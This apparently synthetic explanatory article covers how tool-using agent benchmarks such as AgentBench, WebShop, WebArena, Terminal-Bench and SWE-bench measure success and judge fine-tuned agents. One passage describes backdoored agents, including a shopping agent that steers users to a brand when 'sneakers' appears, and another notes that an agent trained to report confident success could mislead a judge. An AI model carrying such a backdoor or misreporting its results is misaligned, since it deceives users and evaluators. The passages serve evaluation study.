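# Task-success benchmarks for tool-using language model agents, and how they are used to judge fine-tuned agents

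## Agents, tasks and success rates: the background

A tool-using agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, sending commands to other software and reading what comes back. That software may be a web browser, a command shell, a database or an airline's booking system. A benchmark for such agents is a collection of tasks with a method, usually a program, for checking whether the agent did each one. Its main result is the task success rate, the share of tasks that pass the check. Developers use success rates to rank models. Researchers also use them to find out how a model changed after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data or tasks.

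Older language-model benchmarks mostly consisted of questions with fixed answers, scored by comparing labels. Agent benchmarks are harder to build, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The designer has to supply a working environment with tools, and somebody must write a special check for the result, which may be edited files, a changed database or a paragraph of text.

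Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, give a compact description of how an agent runs. At step i the model draws a thought and an action from a probability distribution:

π_θ(thought and action at step i | request, all earlier thoughts, actions and observations)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. The environment executes the action and returns an observation, such as the output of a command, and the next step begins. The model only produces text. A separate program, the harness, extracts the command from the text, runs it, adds the result to the model's input and counts the steps. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states explicitly.

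### The parts of a task

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is an early and much-used suite of tasks for agents, and its operating-system tasks are simple enough to show all the parts of an agent task. Each has an instruction in plain English and a starting state, which consists of a container (a disposable copy of a Linux system) and optional scripts that create the files or user accounts the task needs. The agent uses the bash shell to run commands, and its only other actions are to submit an answer or declare that it has finished. An agent that exceeds the step limit, eight rounds by default, fails the task. The checker is a list of scripts that run at the end.

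Newer suites keep this structure. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes a task in Terminal-Bench, the standard current suite for shell work, as an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution. If the reference solution passes the tests, the designer knows that the task is solvable and that the checker accepts at least one correct solution.

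The step limit can determine which agent scores higher, so a success rate is incomplete without it. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning under different limits, and the trained model's advantage shrinks, disappears or even reverses as the number of allowed turns falls.

### One episode from start to finish

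Before each operating-system task, AgentBench shows the model a worked example to teach it the format. The example is not a test item, and its question is how many files are in `/etc`, the directory where Linux keeps its configuration.

In its first message, the model reasons that it needs to print the files to count them, and gives the command `ls /etc`. The harness runs the command and returns a list of names, including `cron.hourly`, `fuse.conf` and `tmpfiles.d`, cut short with a notice that the output was too long. In its second message, the model notes the truncation and switches to counting with a script, `ls -1 /etc | wc -l`, which prints one name per line and counts the lines. The output is 220. In its third message, the model states that this is the answer and submits it with `answer(220)`. The harness closes the session after three of the eight permitted rounds and starts the checker.

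AgentBench's checking scripts run in a chain. The first script receives the agent's answer, and each later script receives the answer and the outputs of the scripts before it. The agent succeeds if and only if every script ends with exit code 0, which means "no error" in Unix. For the `/etc` question, one script would naturally count the entries in the container and another would compare the count with 220. Other tasks require a change to the system instead of an answer, such as making all files in a directory read-only except the user's own. For these tasks, the agent only declares that it has finished, and the scripts inspect the state of the system.

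That second kind of check illustrates a distinction that matters for every agent benchmark. Anthropic separates the transcript (also called the trajectory), which is the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. A booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

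Even this small example has a flaw. `ls` lists subdirectories along with files and leaves out hidden files, and on Ubuntu both `cron.hourly` and `tmpfiles.d` are directories. So 220 is the number of visible entries in `/etc`, not the number of files, though it is probably what a casual questioner wants. An agent that took the question literally and ran `find /etc -maxdepth 1 -type f | wc -l` would get a different number, and a checker that accepts only 220 would mark it wrong.

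Zhu and colleagues name two properties that a benchmark can lack, outcome validity and task validity. Outcome validity means that the checker accepts an attempt if and only if the agent did the task. A checker that rejects the literal count arguably lacks it. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Counting entries in a directory has reasonable task validity as a test of shell skill, unless the model can guess the number.

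### Success rate, reward and step accuracy

To calculate a success rate, the evaluator runs every task and divides the number of accepted attempts by the total number of attempts. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 42.4% on AgentBench's 144 operating-system test tasks, which is 61 tasks, so one task more or less changes the score by 0.7 points. Each task has a larger effect on a smaller set. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) starts from a baseline of 58.33% on a development set, which is 21 tasks out of 36. One task there changes the score by 2.8 points, so the two decimal places add no information.

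A success rate gives no partial credit. In *E-Bench* (2026), whose tasks run on business databases, an attempt counts only if the final state of the database exactly matches the expected changes. *E-Bench* averages over three attempts per task because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Other ways of combining attempts measure different things, such as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A success rate also depends on which tasks are counted. *TerminalWorld* (2026) reports two rates for each agent, one over all tasks and one that excludes tasks where the harness crashed before the agent could start.

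Some benchmarks instead score each attempt between 0 and 1, with partial credit, and report the average reward. The best-known example is WebShop, a simulated online store that scores a purchase by how many of the requested attributes the product has. Suppose one agent buys exactly the right product half the time and nothing otherwise, while another always buys a product with half of the requested attributes. Both have an average reward of 0.5, but the first has a success rate of 50% and the second 0%.

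The gap between average reward and success rate is large. In *AgentBench*, GPT-3.5-turbo earned an average shopping reward of 64.1 out of 100, a little more than GPT-4. Two years later, *AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the much stronger GPT-5 on a rebuilt version of the same environment and reported a success rate of 33.7%. The rebuilt harness may explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain why a much stronger model scored about half as high. The same results table mixes the two measures. It lists AgentLM-13B, an older fine-tuned agent, at 70.8 for shopping, above the 58.5 of *AgentRL*'s own 14-billion-parameter model. An asterisk marks the older figure as a reward copied from an earlier paper, but the figure is still included in AgentLM's overall average.

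The third measure is per-step accuracy. AgentBench's web-browsing tasks come with a sequence of actions recorded by a human, and a step counts as correct if the model picks the same page element and operation as the human did. Task success would require every step to be correct. Liu and colleagues report step accuracy because even the best models of 2023 had single-digit task success rates. Step accuracy always makes a model look better than task success does. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes a ten-step sequence correctly only 35% of the time. Step accuracy can also be too harsh, since an agent that reaches the goal by a different route is marked wrong at each step that differs from the human's.

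### AgentBench as a suite

The full AgentBench has eight environments: the operating system, a database, a knowledge graph, a card game, lateral-thinking puzzles, household chores in a text simulation, the online store and web browsing. Only the operating system, the database and the household chores use the task success rate as their main measure. To combine these different measures, Liu and colleagues divided each score by its average over the 27 models they tested and averaged the results, so a score of 1.0 is average for those mid-2023 models. GPT-4 scored 4.01. The commercial models averaged 2.15 and the open ones 0.51.

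Those scores are out of date, but the breakdown of failures is still useful. On the database tasks, 53.3% of all runs ended because the model's message did not follow the required format, and the harness did not allow a retry. Some of those models may have been able to write the correct SQL query. A success rate doesn't distinguish formatting failures from an inability to write the query, so fine-tuning can raise a score like this one just by teaching the format.

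Current suites have longer and harder tasks, and their maintainers revise them continually. Terminal-Bench 3.0, from 2026, has 74 tasks across seven domains, and the best models solved about 34% of the tasks. Version 4.0 allows eight hours per task and drops tasks that the latest models always solve, so scores are only comparable within the same version.

### What fine-tuning changes in a model

All the fine-tuning methods discussed here change the weights θ, and therefore the probabilities of the agent's next thought and action. They differ in where the training signal comes from.

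In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples. For an agent, these are recorded trajectories, usually successful ones, and training adjusts the weights to make the recorded messages more probable given what came before them. It does this by reducing the cross-entropy, which for each word fragment in the example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Computing this loss does not involve running commands or checking results. Only a benchmark run can show whether a model that has become very good at imitating a successful agent's messages also completes tasks.

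In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task many times, a reward function scores the attempts, and training makes the steps of the better attempts more likely and the steps of the worse ones less likely. Zhang and colleagues describe the variant now common for agents, in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test, rather than from a second model trained to predict human approval. The check is then used during training instead of only afterwards, so training can reinforce its errors. If the check's correct answer for the number of files in `/etc` is set to 220, and that count includes directories, training will reward counting directories as files.

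Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains and stores the change using fewer numbers, and it works with either signal. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. LoRA freezes each such matrix W and learns an addition to it, so the model uses W + BA, where B is a tall thin matrix and A a short wide one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension (the rank) of 8, B and A together have 65,536. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reports up to 10,000 times fewer trained parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. As *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, B usually starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model, and afterwards the trainer can add BA into W to get an ordinary model of the same size. Training so few parameters can still change behaviour substantially, because the thin matrices restrict the rank of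 the change and not its size.

### Did it improve, and did it keep the rest?

People rerun benchmarks on a fine-tuned agent to check whether it improved at what they trained it for and whether it can still do everything else. Anthropic's engineers build separate test sets for these two purposes. "Capability" tests should start with a low pass rate, so there is room to improve, while "regression" tests should have a pass rate near 100%, so that any drop signals that the agent has got worse at something it could already do.

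An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows why the second question needs its own measurement. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general model with 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on AgentBench's database tasks alone. Averaged over four runs, its success rate rose from 48.4% to 73.9% on those tasks and from 26.0% to 43.1% on the operating-system tasks, which it had not trained on. But its success rate fell from 35.3% to 26.2% on the knowledge-graph tasks and from 8.7% to 0.2% on the household chores, and these falls were larger than the variation between runs. Anyone who had tested only the database and operating-system tasks would have concluded that the training helped on every kind of task.

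In studies of backdoors, the second question is nearly the only one that matters. A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody has implanted in a model and that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model is supposed to behave normally. In an agent, the trigger may be in the user's request or in something the environment returns, such as a web page or a product listing. Yang and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that serves most requests properly but steers towards one brand whenever the user asks for sneakers. Because "sneakers" is an ordinary word, customers would set off the backdoor without knowing it, and a tester who does not know the trigger cannot be sure that a set of everyday tasks is free of it.

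A backdoored agent's clean performance is its success rate on ordinary tasks without the trigger. Studies usually also report the attack success rate, which is how often the implanted behaviour occurs when the trigger is present, and the false trigger rate, which is how often it occurs when the trigger is absent. A claim that a backdoored agent keeps its normal performance is a claim about clean performance, and it is only as reliable as the measure used to support it. *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024), for instance, supports its claim with the share of steps that the agent gets right. As with web browsing in AgentBench, this share can stay high while the agent completes few tasks.

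## Setting and checking web tasks

AgentBench takes its web-browsing tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web pages. Recording pages is one way to avoid the problems of testing on a real website, which changes from day to day, belongs to someone else and retains any changes an agent makes. A designer can also build an imitation site, host a copy of a real one, or use the live web despite these problems. This choice largely determines how the checker works, because a program can inspect a site's database only if the evaluator controls it.

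### Recorded pages: Mind2Web

In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) collected 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. They paid crowd workers to think up a task for a given site and carry it out in a browser that recorded every page and action. The researchers checked the recordings, threw out 61 of the original 2,411, and reworded 390 task descriptions to match what the worker had done. A task takes 7.3 actions on average, and a page has more than 1,100 elements (buttons, links, text boxes and so on) to choose from.

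An action in Mind2Web consists of a page element and an operation on it, which can be clicking, typing text or selecting an option. At each step the agent receives the task description, the recorded page and the list of earlier actions, and predicts the next action. As in AgentBench, a step succeeds if the predicted element and operation match the human's, and a task succeeds if every step does.

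The harness never carries out the agent's chosen action in a browser. After a wrong prediction, it moves on to the next recorded page, and the list of earlier actions shows what the human did, as *Guiding VLM Agents with Process Rewards at Inference Time for GUI Navigation* (2025) explains. A mistake therefore never takes the agent to the wrong page, so the agent never gets the chance to notice it and go back.

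This makes step success a poor guide to task success. The largest model that Deng and colleagues fine-tuned got 52.0% of steps right on new tasks from familiar websites, but completed only 13 of the 252 tasks (5.2%). A smaller version of the same model got 50.3% of steps right and completed 18 tasks. That difference may well be due to chance, in which case the task success rates can't rank these models, and the step scores rank them only on how closely they imitate a person. There is also no formula for converting one score into the other. If errors were independent, a model that gets 52% of steps right would complete about 1% of seven-step tasks. The real figure was five times higher, presumably because some tasks are short or easy and the errors are concentrated in the others.

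An agent can get a low step score even if it would succeed on the real site by a different route. One departure from the human's route can also spoil the next step, because the recorded page is then one the agent would not have visited. The matching can be too strict even when the agent follows the human's route. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes a more lenient comparison that also accepts an element whose type and text match the target's. This change raised the agent's element accuracy and task success by 8% on average.

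Some papers also score the operation alone, but this score is nearly useless because most recorded actions are clicks. *Ponder & Press* (2024) shows that a program that answers "click" at every step scores over 80%.

Scores on Mind2Web have risen slowly. The best model of 2023 got between 39% and 52% of steps right, depending on the test set. *Guiding VLM Agents* reports 47.1% for a plain agent and 49.2% for one that uses a second model to rate possible actions. Agents improved far more on other web tests over the same period, so Mind2Web scores may partly reflect how hard it is to guess which of several reasonable routes the person who recorded the task took. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) keeps the recorded test but adds runs on the live websites to better measure whole-task success.

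Recordings are convenient because they need no resetting and stay the same, so scores from 2023 and from this year refer to identical pages even though the websites themselves have changed. Mind2Web also suits the study of fine-tuning because it has separate test sets for new tasks on familiar websites, for new websites, and for subject areas absent from the training data. The model that scored 52.0% on new tasks on familiar websites scored 38.9% on new websites and 39.6% on new subject areas.

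### A simulated shop: WebShop

In an imitation site the agent's actions have consequences. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built an online shop with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. Crowd workers wrote 12,087 shopping instructions for it, each with one target product in mind. The agent can type a search query or press a button on the current page, and nothing else. Pressing "Buy" ends the episode, and a program then compares the purchase with the instruction and calculates a reward between 0 and 1:

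r = r_type × (matching attributes + matching options + 1 if the price is within the limit) / (requested attributes + requested options + 1)

Attributes are short phrases, such as "waterproof", that the designers extracted from the product descriptions and that the agent cannot see. Options are choices the customer makes on the product page, such as colour or size. The factor r_type compares the text of the purchased product with that of the target product, and is low if they are obviously different kinds of product. Without it, an agent could earn a high reward for buying the wrong groceries. Yao and colleagues give the example of butter and plant-based meat, which may both be cruelty-free, non-GMO and available in a pack of two.

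One of their instructions asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. It contains two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and the price limit, so the denominator is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Suppose an agent buys waterproof sneakers in the right colour for 75 dollars, but they have hard soles. The type is right, so r_type is 1, and the reward is (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If the agent also doesn't select the colour, the reward is (1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Sneakers that meet only the price limit earn 0.25.

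The customer has the wrong shoes in all three cases. WebShop's success rate counts only purchases with a reward of exactly 1, while its "score" is 100 times the average reward. The two are related by a simple identity:

average reward = success rate + (1 − success rate) × average reward of the failed attempts

The last term makes the measures diverge, and it can be worked out from the published results:

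| Buyer | Average reward | Success rate | Average reward of failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 0.456 | 9.6% | 0.40 |
| Best model (2022) | 0.624 | 28.7% | 0.47 |
| Human experts | 0.821 | 59.6% | 0.56 |

An agent following the simple rule pastes the whole instruction into the search box and buys the first result without choosing any options. It earns nearly half of the maximum reward but makes the right purchase one time in ten.

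Because of this identity, fine-tuning could lower the best model's success rate from 28.7% to 20% without changing its average reward, if the average reward on its failed purchases rose from 0.47 to 0.53. An evaluator who looked only at average reward would miss that the agent now served almost a third fewer customers properly. This matters for the studies that run backdoored agents on WebShop.

Even the success rate can undercount correct choices. An agent can choose any product that fits the request, so any red shirt satisfies a request for a red shirt. But the checker relies on extracted attributes, so an agent asked for a shoe with a soft sole can choose one and still lose a point if the phrase is missing from the shoe's attribute list. Yao and colleagues attribute some of the low human scores to crowd workers who lacked patience and consistency. Imperfect attribute lists may explain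 part of the rest, in which case no agent could reach 100%.

Each WebShop episode starts at the search page, and purchases don't change the shop. The search engine is deterministic, so the same query always returns the same list, and the catalogue stays as it was in 2022. More recent success rates are surprisingly low. GPT-5 scored 33.7% on AgentRL's rebuilt version, only five points more than the best model of 2022. Yao and colleagues also tried their agents on the real Amazon and eBay sites and got similar results, which suggests that WebShop scores had some connection to performance on real sites, at least for agents of that time.

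### Copies of working websites: WebArena

WebArena gives the agent complete, working websites on the evaluator's own machines. They include a shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum, a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab, and a map. The 812 tasks range from looking up a fact to placing an order or posting a message.

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the three kinds of check in the original benchmark. The first looks for the expected content in the agent's answer, and the second compares the address of the last page in the browser with the expected address. The third inspects the state of the website afterwards, for example to see whether a new post has appeared, but all three can give a wrong result.

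Comparing an agent's answer with a reference answer works badly when the question is vague about the answer's format. One WebArena task is to find the full address of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls by road. *v1.0.0*, a migration guide from ServiceNow, the software company that maintains an audited version of WebArena, includes an answer from an agent on the public leaderboard. The agent gave only one airport, Buffalo-Niagara, with its street, town, county, state, postcode and country. The reference answer in the audited version lists two airports, each with a name, state and postcode. The agent got the airports wrong, but a checker that compares strings could also reject a correct answer for including the county.

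Checking the final address has the opposite fault. The original checker accepts an attempt if the agent runs out of steps on the right page, even if the agent never recognized that it had arrived. Inspecting the site's state is the most convincing of the three checks, but the inspecting program often finds its target by its position in the page's code, so any change of layout can break the check. ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* gives this as a reason for abandoning the method.

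Unlike WebShop, these sites keep the changes an agent makes. If one task has the agent place an order, the correct answer to a later task about the customer's most recent order will differ from the one on file. The original task files had a field for marking tasks that needed a reset, but according to ServiceNow it was set to "false" for every task, so evaluators have to arrange the resets themselves. Chow and colleagues ran five copies of the sites side by side and reset each according to the benchmark's protocol. Resetting used to be a heavy job because the GitLab copy alone took up more than 100 GB. In February 2026 the maintainers released versions up to 92% smaller, as they announce in ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*.

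The cost of running 812 tasks is also why WebArena-Lite is popular. It is a selection of 165 tasks that first appeared in the VisualAgentBench suite, and each task is worth 0.6 percentage points. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.5 with a limit of 25 steps, after human reviewers had corrected the checker's verdicts. The agent completed 57 tasks in one configuration and 63 in another that added what the paper calls Guide Text, although some tasks that succeeded without Guide Text failed with it. Common causes of the 102 failures that remained with Guide Text were endless scrolling, answering too early and actions in an invalid format.

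### WebArena Verified and its network checks

The audited version is called WebArena Verified. Its developers reviewed all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected reference answers and replaced the checkers. This reduced false negatives (successful attempts that the checker rejects) by about 11% for the one baseline agent they tested, according to the abstract of *WebArena Verified*. They also selected a "Hard" subset that takes fewer resources to run. It had 137 tasks in that paper and has 258 in the current software, so "Hard" scores are comparable only if they come from the same release.

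Agents now have to give their answer in a fixed structure that contains the type of task they think they performed (retrieving, changing or navigating), a status and the data. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* works through task 108, "Get the monthly count of successful orders 01/2023-05/2023". The sample answer labels the months "Jan", "Feb", "March", "April" and "May". The checker converts these to full month names in lower case, standardizes numbers in a similar way, and compares the result with the stored counts of 12, 7, 5, 9 and 5. It doesn't use a language model, so the same answer always gets the same verdict. Requiring the task type also helps the checker catch agents that only open the right page when the task was to read a number from it.

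For tasks that involve navigating or changing something, the checker reads the network log, which records every request the browser sent and every reply it received. If the task is to open the page for product 123, the checker finds the last navigation request in the log and tests whether the address ends in `/products/123` and whether the server returned status 200, which means the page loaded. It can also test which page the agent came from and, for a form, what the browser submitted.

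Because the log is a file, an evaluator can correct a faulty check and rescore old runs without starting the websites again. However, ServiceNow acknowledges that a network log can't show whether a particular text appears on the page, or verify content that loads later. For a task that changes something, the log contains the request to make the change and the server's reply. This transcript is good evidence that the change happened, but it doesn't check the outcome directly.

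The difference becomes plain with agents that use a website's API instead of clicking. Many websites have an API, a set of commands that programs can send directly to the server. Chow and colleagues built an agent called Baya, which writes a complete program of these commands before it interacts with the website. When a browser agent posts a message on the forum, the browser submits a form to a certain address and the server replies with a redirect. WebArena Verified marks the task as successful if it finds both events in the log. Baya can create the same post by sending a request with different contents to a different address, outside the monitored browser. The post exists, but the checker rejects the attempt because the expected request is missing from the log. In the terms of Zhu and colleagues, this is a failure of outcome validity. It is worse than random error for comparing agents because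 it affects only one kind of agent.

Chow and colleagues avoided this problem by using the older checks of answers and website states with the corrected tasks. Where the old check was for a final address, they visited the page, found something that appears only there, and required the agent to report it. The audited set included 623 tasks that each involved only one of their four sites. They discarded 42 of these, nearly 7%, because the wording was ambiguous or even a perfect browser agent could not reliably do them.

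### What current agents score on WebArena

In 2026, agents that work through the browser usually score between 50% and 60%. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, report 60.1% for GPT-5.2 and 55.0% for the smaller GPT-5 mini on WebArena Verified. Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, ran three newer models on 100 tasks from each of four WebArena sites, five times each, and their ordinary agent averaged 55.1%.

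These numbers depend heavily on the software around the model. Chow and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, and so did Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *WEB$HELL*, who used a random sample of 100 tasks. Their results together show the range for a single model:

| Study | How GPT-5.6 Luna used the websites | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Browser (average of three agents) | 100 | 54.7% |
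| Chow and colleagues | Browser | 581 | 62.0% |
| Chow and colleagues | Browser and API | 581 | 70.4% |
| Chow and colleagues | Program of API commands (Baya) | 581 | 72.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | Browser, web search and plain-text pages | 100 | 74.0% |

The two studies also use different tasks and checkers, so only rows from the same study are strictly comparable. Even so, Kim and colleagues' two rows differ by 19 points with the same model, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini differ by only five in Wei and colleagues' test. Changing the harness between the "before" and "after" runs could easily shift the score more than fine-tuning does.

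The averages also hide large differences between sites. With only a browser, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 70.7% of the tasks on the shop's administration pages and 43.4% of those on the forum. Adding the API raised the administration rate to 89.3% but did not change the forum rate. Baya completed 83.0% of the forum tasks, but its developers had written special commands for actions the forum's API does not support, such as voting and replying.

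### Live sites

On the live web, an agent has to work with the current version of each site, including its pop-ups and access restrictions. WebVoyager is the best-known live-web benchmark, with 643 tasks on 15 popular websites such as Amazon and Booking.com. Online-Mind2Web uses tasks like Mind2Web's, but on live sites. An evaluator can open a fresh browser session for each task but cannot reset the site itself, and the correct answer to a question about prices or availability may change overnight.

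As a result, the number of usable tasks shrinks over time. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025), a report by the French company H on its own agent, gives a WebVoyager score of 97.1% on 590 of the 643 tasks. Others had selected these 590 after changes to the websites made some of the original tasks obsolete. If the 53 missing tasks counted as failures, the score would be 89.1%. Leaving out impossible tasks is reasonable, but a new score on 590 tasks and an old one on 643 are not directly comparable. *Emergence WebVoyager*, an audit of the benchmark, found that ambiguous tasks and differences in how research groups ran them also make scores harder to compare.

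The same agent scored 69.6% on WebArena, after the company made some refinements to that benchmark's implementation. The two benchmarks have different tasks and checkers, so it would be a mistake to conclude from these scores that real websites are easier than copies.

Copied sites also have a weakness, because they never change or break as live sites do. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) studied the effect of changing designs under controlled conditions. It uses an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop built on WebShop's software, each with six interfaces in the style of different periods of the web. The 231 goals stay the same throughout, so any difference in the success rate comes from the interface. Agents that work from screenshots were sensitive to the changes, and agents that read the page as text became brittle after being fine-tuned on a single version. A fine-tuned agent's score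 on a frozen site may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the layout. *WAREX* (Kara and colleagues) simulated common website failures during runs of WebArena, WebVoyager and a third benchmark, and success rates dropped significantly on all three.

### Judging models and how far they agree with people

On a live site, a language model usually judges whether the agent succeeded. It reads the task, the agent's final answer and some record of the run, often screenshots. *WebPageBench* (2026) says that such judges can work anywhere on the open web, but any mistakes they make carry over into the benchmark's results. It adds that nobody seems to have established how reliable they are in languages other than English.

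The main test of judges against people is *AgentRewardBench* (2025). Experts reviewed 1,302 trajectories from agents based on four language models, run on five web benchmarks. For each trajectory, they recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects and whether it repeated itself. The researchers then gave the same trajectories to 12 judging models. No judge was best on all five benchmarks, so an evaluator has to test a judge on the kind of task at hand.

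The same study compared rule-based checkers with the experts and found that the rule-based checkers tend to report too few successes. That fits the airport addresses and the rejected API agents. The experts also noted side effects, which neither kind of checker usually covers. An agent that buys the right item but also changes the customer's delivery address may still count as successful.

High agreement rates can overstate how reliable a checker is. Ishmam and Marino report that their checking programs agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of a set of trajectories. The trajectories came from a strong agent working with plans that people had refined, and the judge accepted 757 of the 768, so a checker that accepted everything would have agreed with it 98.6% of the time. The comparison also involved no human verdicts.

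Knowing a judge's two error rates separately is more useful. If a judge accepts 90% of successful attempts and 20% of failed ones, an agent with a true success rate of 30% gets a reported rate of 0.9 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 41%, and an agent with a true rate of 60% gets 0.9 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 62%. Both scores are too high, and the real difference of 30 points shrinks to 21. Using this judge would therefore understate any drop in success rate caused by fine-tuning.

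That calculation assumes that the judge makes the same errors with both agents, but fine-tuning can change those errors. If training teaches an agent to end every run with a confident report of success, and that report influences the judge's verdict, the judge will mark more of the agent's failed runs as successes. To rule this out, people have to check a sample of verdicts on both the original and the fine-tuned agent.

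## Setting and checking shell and coding tasks

Shell and coding tasks avoid most of the problems that websites cause, because the evaluator controls the entire computer the agent works on. Every attempt can start from an identical copy of the system, and a program can read any file on it afterwards. The hard part is writing tests that accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one.

### How Terminal-Bench packages a task

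*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* shows that all the parts of a Terminal-Bench task are files in one directory. One of these files, the Dockerfile, contains instructions for building a container image, which is a snapshot of a complete Linux system. The harness creates a fresh container from this image for each attempt, so if an agent deletes system files, the next attempt is unaffected.

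For version 3.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers tested each task with the reference solution, a strong agent and an agent that tries to cheat, to make sure the task was well defined.

A task that depends on the outside world can still become unsolvable. Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the project, gives the example of a task to download a YouTube video. The maintainers dropped it in version 2.0 because YouTube's bot protections kept changing.

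### One task from instruction to verdict

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reproduces the instruction for a task from the benchmark's first version. The agent gets a file of measurements from a Raman spectrometer, an instrument that shines a laser at a sample and records the scattered light. The sample is graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, and its spectrum has two prominent peaks, called G and 2D. The agent has to fit a curve to each peak and save four numbers for each (`x0`, `gamma`, `amplitude` and `offset`) in a file named `results.json`.

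The harness creates the container and passes the instruction to the model. In the benchmark's standard harness, Terminus 2, the model types keystrokes into a terminal session that stays open throughout, as *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* describes. A sensible agent would print the first lines of the data, write a short Python script that fits a curve around each peak, check the fit and save the numbers. The usual curve for such a peak is the Lorentzian:

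y = offset + amplitude × gamma² / ((x − x0)² + gamma²)

Here x0 is the peak's position, amplitude is its height above the background, offset is the background level, and gamma is half the peak's width at half its height.

The tests run when the agent finishes or its time runs out. For this task, they need to open `results.json` and compare eight numbers with stored values, allowing some tolerance because two correct fits rarely agree to the last digit. The attempt fails if any test fails, so an agent that fits both peaks correctly but saves the file in the wrong folder gets the same score as one that does nothing.

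The instruction doesn't define the four numbers. Some people use gamma for the full width of the peak, which is twice the gamma in the formula above, and some fitting software reports the area under the peak as its amplitude. An agent that followed either convention could fit the data correctly and still fail a test written for that formula. Running the reference solution would not expose this problem, because its author presumably used the same convention as the tests.

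Other tests measure a quantity and compare it with a threshold. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must speed up a slow database query. The test times the agent's query, accepts it if the time is below a limit, and discards the measurement. Of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, 18 work this way. Dong and colleagues reran 13 of them with four models, changing the tests only to print the measurement. On a task called portfolio-optimization, every run by three of the models passed, but the median speedup was 10.9-fold for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two. If fine-tuning eliminated Opus 5's entire advantage, its success rate on the task would still be 100%.

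### Terminal-Bench's current version

The newest version of Terminal-Bench, 4.0, has 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. To make it, the maintainers removed eight tasks from version 3.0: two were solved by the latest models on all five attempts, two had problems with refusals, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. They also corrected 19 tasks and reset the time, memory and processor limits, which can affect scores.

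The version number now shows what evaluators have to redo. If the first digit changes, they must rerun their agents. If the second changes, they only need to run the new tests on the files from old runs. If the third changes, the old scores remain valid. Anyone comparing a model before and after fine-tuning should therefore keep the final files from both sets of runs, so that they can rescore both if a test is corrected.

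On version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 34.4%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 33.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Most of the remaining errors in version 4.0 are refusals and outputs that exceed the length limit. Fine-tuning a model to refuse less could therefore raise its score without making it better at shell work.

### SWE-bench and its two sets of tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent receives a report of a problem that the project's developers have already solved, along with the code as it was before their fix. The agent has to change the code to solve the problem. The developers' fix is the reference solution.

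According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an agent's change must pass two sets of tests that the agent doesn't see. The first set fails on the old code, so passing it indicates that the problem is fixed. The second set already passes on the old code, so passing it again indicates that the agent hasn't broken anything else.

One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites, which accepted usernames ending in a line break. Django checked each username against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python `$` also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted "alice" followed by a line break. The developers replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. They made this change in both of Django's username validators, one for plain English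 letters and the other for all alphabets.

Suppose the tests try two usernames on both validators: "alice" with a line break, which Django should reject, and "jane.doe", which it should accept. These are the results for several possible changes:

| Agent's change | "alice" with a line break | "jane.doe" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wrongly accepted | Accepted | Fail |
| `\Z` in both validators | Rejected | Accepted | Pass |
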